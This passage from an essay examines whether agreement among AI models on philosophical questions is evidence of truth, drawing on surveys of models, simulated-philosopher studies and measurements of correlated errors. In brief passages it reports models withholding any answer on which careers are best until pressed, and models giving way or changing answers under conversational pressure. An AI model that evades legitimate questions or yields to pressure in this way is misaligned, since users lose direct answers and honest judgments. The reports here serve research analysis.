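The debaters did better at refuting specific claims. The Empiricist relied on the logical positivists' rule that only testable statements about the physical world are meaningful. The Supernaturalist gave the standard reply that nobody can test the rule itself, and the judge agreed. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than o4-mini and would presumably find better refutations, but a judge would still need some standard for weighing the premises that neither side had refuted.

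In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how firmly models hold their moral choices. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and two Chinese models, Ernie and ChatGLM, 472 moral scenarios in Chinese. After a model had chosen, another model argued for the opposite choice for two rounds. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly kept to their choices, and the Chinese models were less firm. Firmness is a good sign only if the model chose well in the first place, and all four models are now badly out of date.

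### How models answer the PhilPapers questions

If models start with similar opinions, they may agree at the end of a debate even if the arguments had no effect. To check whether models do start with similar opinions, several people have given them the questions that Bourget and Chalmers put to philosophers in 2020.

*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports how five models answered 40 of the survey's questions in January 2025. All five chose compatibilism about free will. Five philosophers picked at random from the 2020 respondents, 59% of whom were compatibilists, would all be compatibilists only about 7% of the time. The models disagreed more about ethics, choosing deontology, virtue ethics or a mixture of theories.

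Those models are now old, but newer ones agree on a lot too. *LLMs Views on Philosophy 2026* reports five runs each of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2. In every run, every model accepted that we can know some things independently of experience, as do 73% of philosophers. Every model would also divert a runaway trolley to save five people, and none would push a man off a footbridge to do so. The models answered that there is a hard problem of consciousness 90% of the time, compared with 62% of philosophers.

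Philosophers are divided over Newcomb's problem, in which you may take a closed box, or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Here too, the two strongest models gave the same answer every time, taking only the closed box.

Such answers may not reflect settled opinions. In the 2025 comparison, GPT-4o's answer was to push the man, but it did not give that answer in any of its five runs in 2026. The two projects worded their instructions differently, and that alone may have changed the answer.

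David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, also gave the survey to various models. According to the university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that the models "compress the disagreement space", meaning they often agree where philosophers don't. Their answers also leaned toward effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. He suggests training data and developers' instructions as possible causes. He also warns against calling the answers beliefs, partly because models may change them under pressure in conversation.

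*The AIs Seem Like EAs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in practical advice. In May 2026 its author asked seven models, some in several configurations, about giving money and about which jobs are morally best. The answers strongly resembled effective altruists' advice. On jobs, the models usually recommended nothing until the author told them that people disagree and they should pick an answer anyway.

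#### Models that imitate philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) asked models to answer as 277 real philosophers would, given details such as their specialties and doctorates. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured their variance. The average was 0.062 among the philosophers themselves, 0.043 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitated them and 0.026 when GPT-5.1 did. The models tended to give similar answers for specialists in the same area. Shi and Haupt call the result artificial consensus.

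Part of this gap probably comes from the method, which had the models give their most likely answer each time. If a philosopher's profile contains nothing about free will, the best single guess is compatibilism, and a model that makes the best guess for every such philosopher will produce 277 compatibilists. It could do this even if its own probability estimates implied that many of them are not. Still, anyone who replaced a panel of philosophers with simulated ones would see much less disagreement than there is.

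The same thing could happen with a model's own opinions. When a view has only a modest majority in the books a model learned from, the model can still give that view every time because it is the most common one.

### What experts think of AI-written philosophy

There is little systematic evidence yet about how good AI-written philosophy is. The first *AI Philosophy Competition* invited essays written mainly by AI, along with reports of how the entrants produced them. The judges include Chalmers, Cappelen and Hilary Greaves. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and results are due at the end of January.

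A strong winner would show that AI can write philosophy that experts admire. But the entries are all mainly AI-generated, so the competition won't directly compare them with human work. It also won't show that the winning essay's conclusion is true, since philosophers regularly admire papers they disagree with. A more useful test of the power of AI arguments would be to ask the judges for their opinion on each essay's question before and after they read the essay.

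Until there are results from blind comparisons, people are mostly trading impressions. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) disputes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs." The reader says that human brains may also work partly by predicting what comes next, and that the newer models seem good at grasping what people are trying to say. We can't infer from either point how a blind comparison would turn out.

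### How much agreement between models is worth

Suppose ten AI systems all conclude that compatibilism is true. If each has a 60% chance of being right, they reach their conclusions independently, and the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, then compatibilism is about 98% likely to be true. But if nine of them copied the tenth, compatibilism is only 60% likely to be true. Whether people could trust AI systems where they converge, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, depends on which case real systems are closer to.

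A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between. Let *k* be the number of systems and *r* the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of independent opinions is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the amount of random error left after averaging. If *k* opinions each have variance *v* and their errors are independent, their average has variance *v*/*k*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The formula gives the smaller number of independent opinions whose average would have that same variance.

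Ten systems with a correlation of 0.8 count for 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent opinions. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.8, that limit is 1.25.

#### What the measured correlations are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judgments were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. An error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may have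 been reasonable answers.

Newer models can be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Each agreed with the trusted answer more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Their errors were more closely correlated than those of three Gemini models, even though they come from three companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that more accurate models tend to have more closely correlated errors.

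But more independence does not always make a group more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of this larger group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Similarly, adding coin tosses to a panel of experts would add independent votes without improving the panel's judgment.

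*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answers to hard science questions, with high confidence. It goes too far, however, in warning that agreement between models from different developers is not in itself evidence that they are right. Kohli's nine models were right on 91% of the items on which they were unanimous, while their majority answer was right on only 72% of all items. Agreement therefore made an answer more likely to be right, though much less than independent agreement would have.

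All these measurements used questions with accepted answers, because calculating the correlation between errors requires knowing which answers are wrong. For questions about free will, the correlation is unknown and could be 0.2 or 0.9. It can't be inferred from agreement alone, since ten systems might agree because they share a mistake or because they are all good at philosophy.

#### Why models might agree

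Companies train their leading models on much of the same writing and then tune them in similar ways, for example by rewarding answers that people like. It isn't clear how much the tuning contributes to the errors the models share. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common tuning method and found that the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is some evidence that tuning doesn't generally make models' errors more alike, but companies tune their models far more extensively than the study did.

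Models may also agree because one gives in. Giovannelli and Kent say that AI debaters typically agree early unless a separate judge evaluates their arguments. A commenter on *LLMs Views on Philosophy 2026* describes an exchange in which GPT-5 defended moral realism, Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism, and Opus eventually conceded. Opus may have conceded because GPT-5 had better arguments, because GPT-5 was merely more persuasive, or because Opus was more inclined to give way.

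### Telling discovery from inheritance

Researchers could start by swapping the sides in that exchange. If GPT-5 also wins as the anti-realist, the result is better evidence about the two models than about morality. If moral realism wins again, the position has some advantage. Researchers would need many such debates, with different models and differently worded questions, because a single concession could be a fluke. They would also need judges with different standards, since Giovannelli and Kent could reverse the result by changing the judge's instructions.

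A position can win whichever model defends it, either because the arguments for it are better or because both models learned to favor it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change what the models learn. For example, they could train two models on the same arguments about free will but vary how many authors endorse each conclusion. Compatibilists would make up 60% of the authors in one model's training texts, and incompatibilists 60% in the other's. If each model ended up with the majority view in its texts, the models would have inherited their answers. If both became compatibilists after studying and debating the arguments, the number of endorsements could not explain their agreement.

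A third model could be trained on texts that never discuss free will. Researchers could then test whether it generates the Consequence Argument unprompted and whether it rates the argument as convincing. They could not remove every influence, though, because many ordinary stories include people who blame one another and wonder whether they could have acted differently.

The test would also need a control with known answers. Researchers could make a false mathematical claim the majority view in some models' training texts and check whether debate corrected it. If the models kept the mistake despite an available proof, their agreement about free will would be very weak evidence for the view they agreed on. If they corrected it, that would show that debate can overcome an inherited opinion when a proof exists, but not that it can do so when the dispute is about a premise that can be denied.

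If the models passed all these tests and still converged on compatibilism, that would be much better evidence than ten existing models giving the same answer to a survey. It would not be conclusive, because every model would still have learned from human writing, and people may share a bias about freedom that no selection of training texts could remove.

Almost anyone could now try swapping sides, since Giovannelli and Kent spent only about $125 on all their experiments. Training capable models from scratch on altered texts would cost far more, and models small enough to train cheaply would probably be too bad at philosophy for their agreement to mean much.
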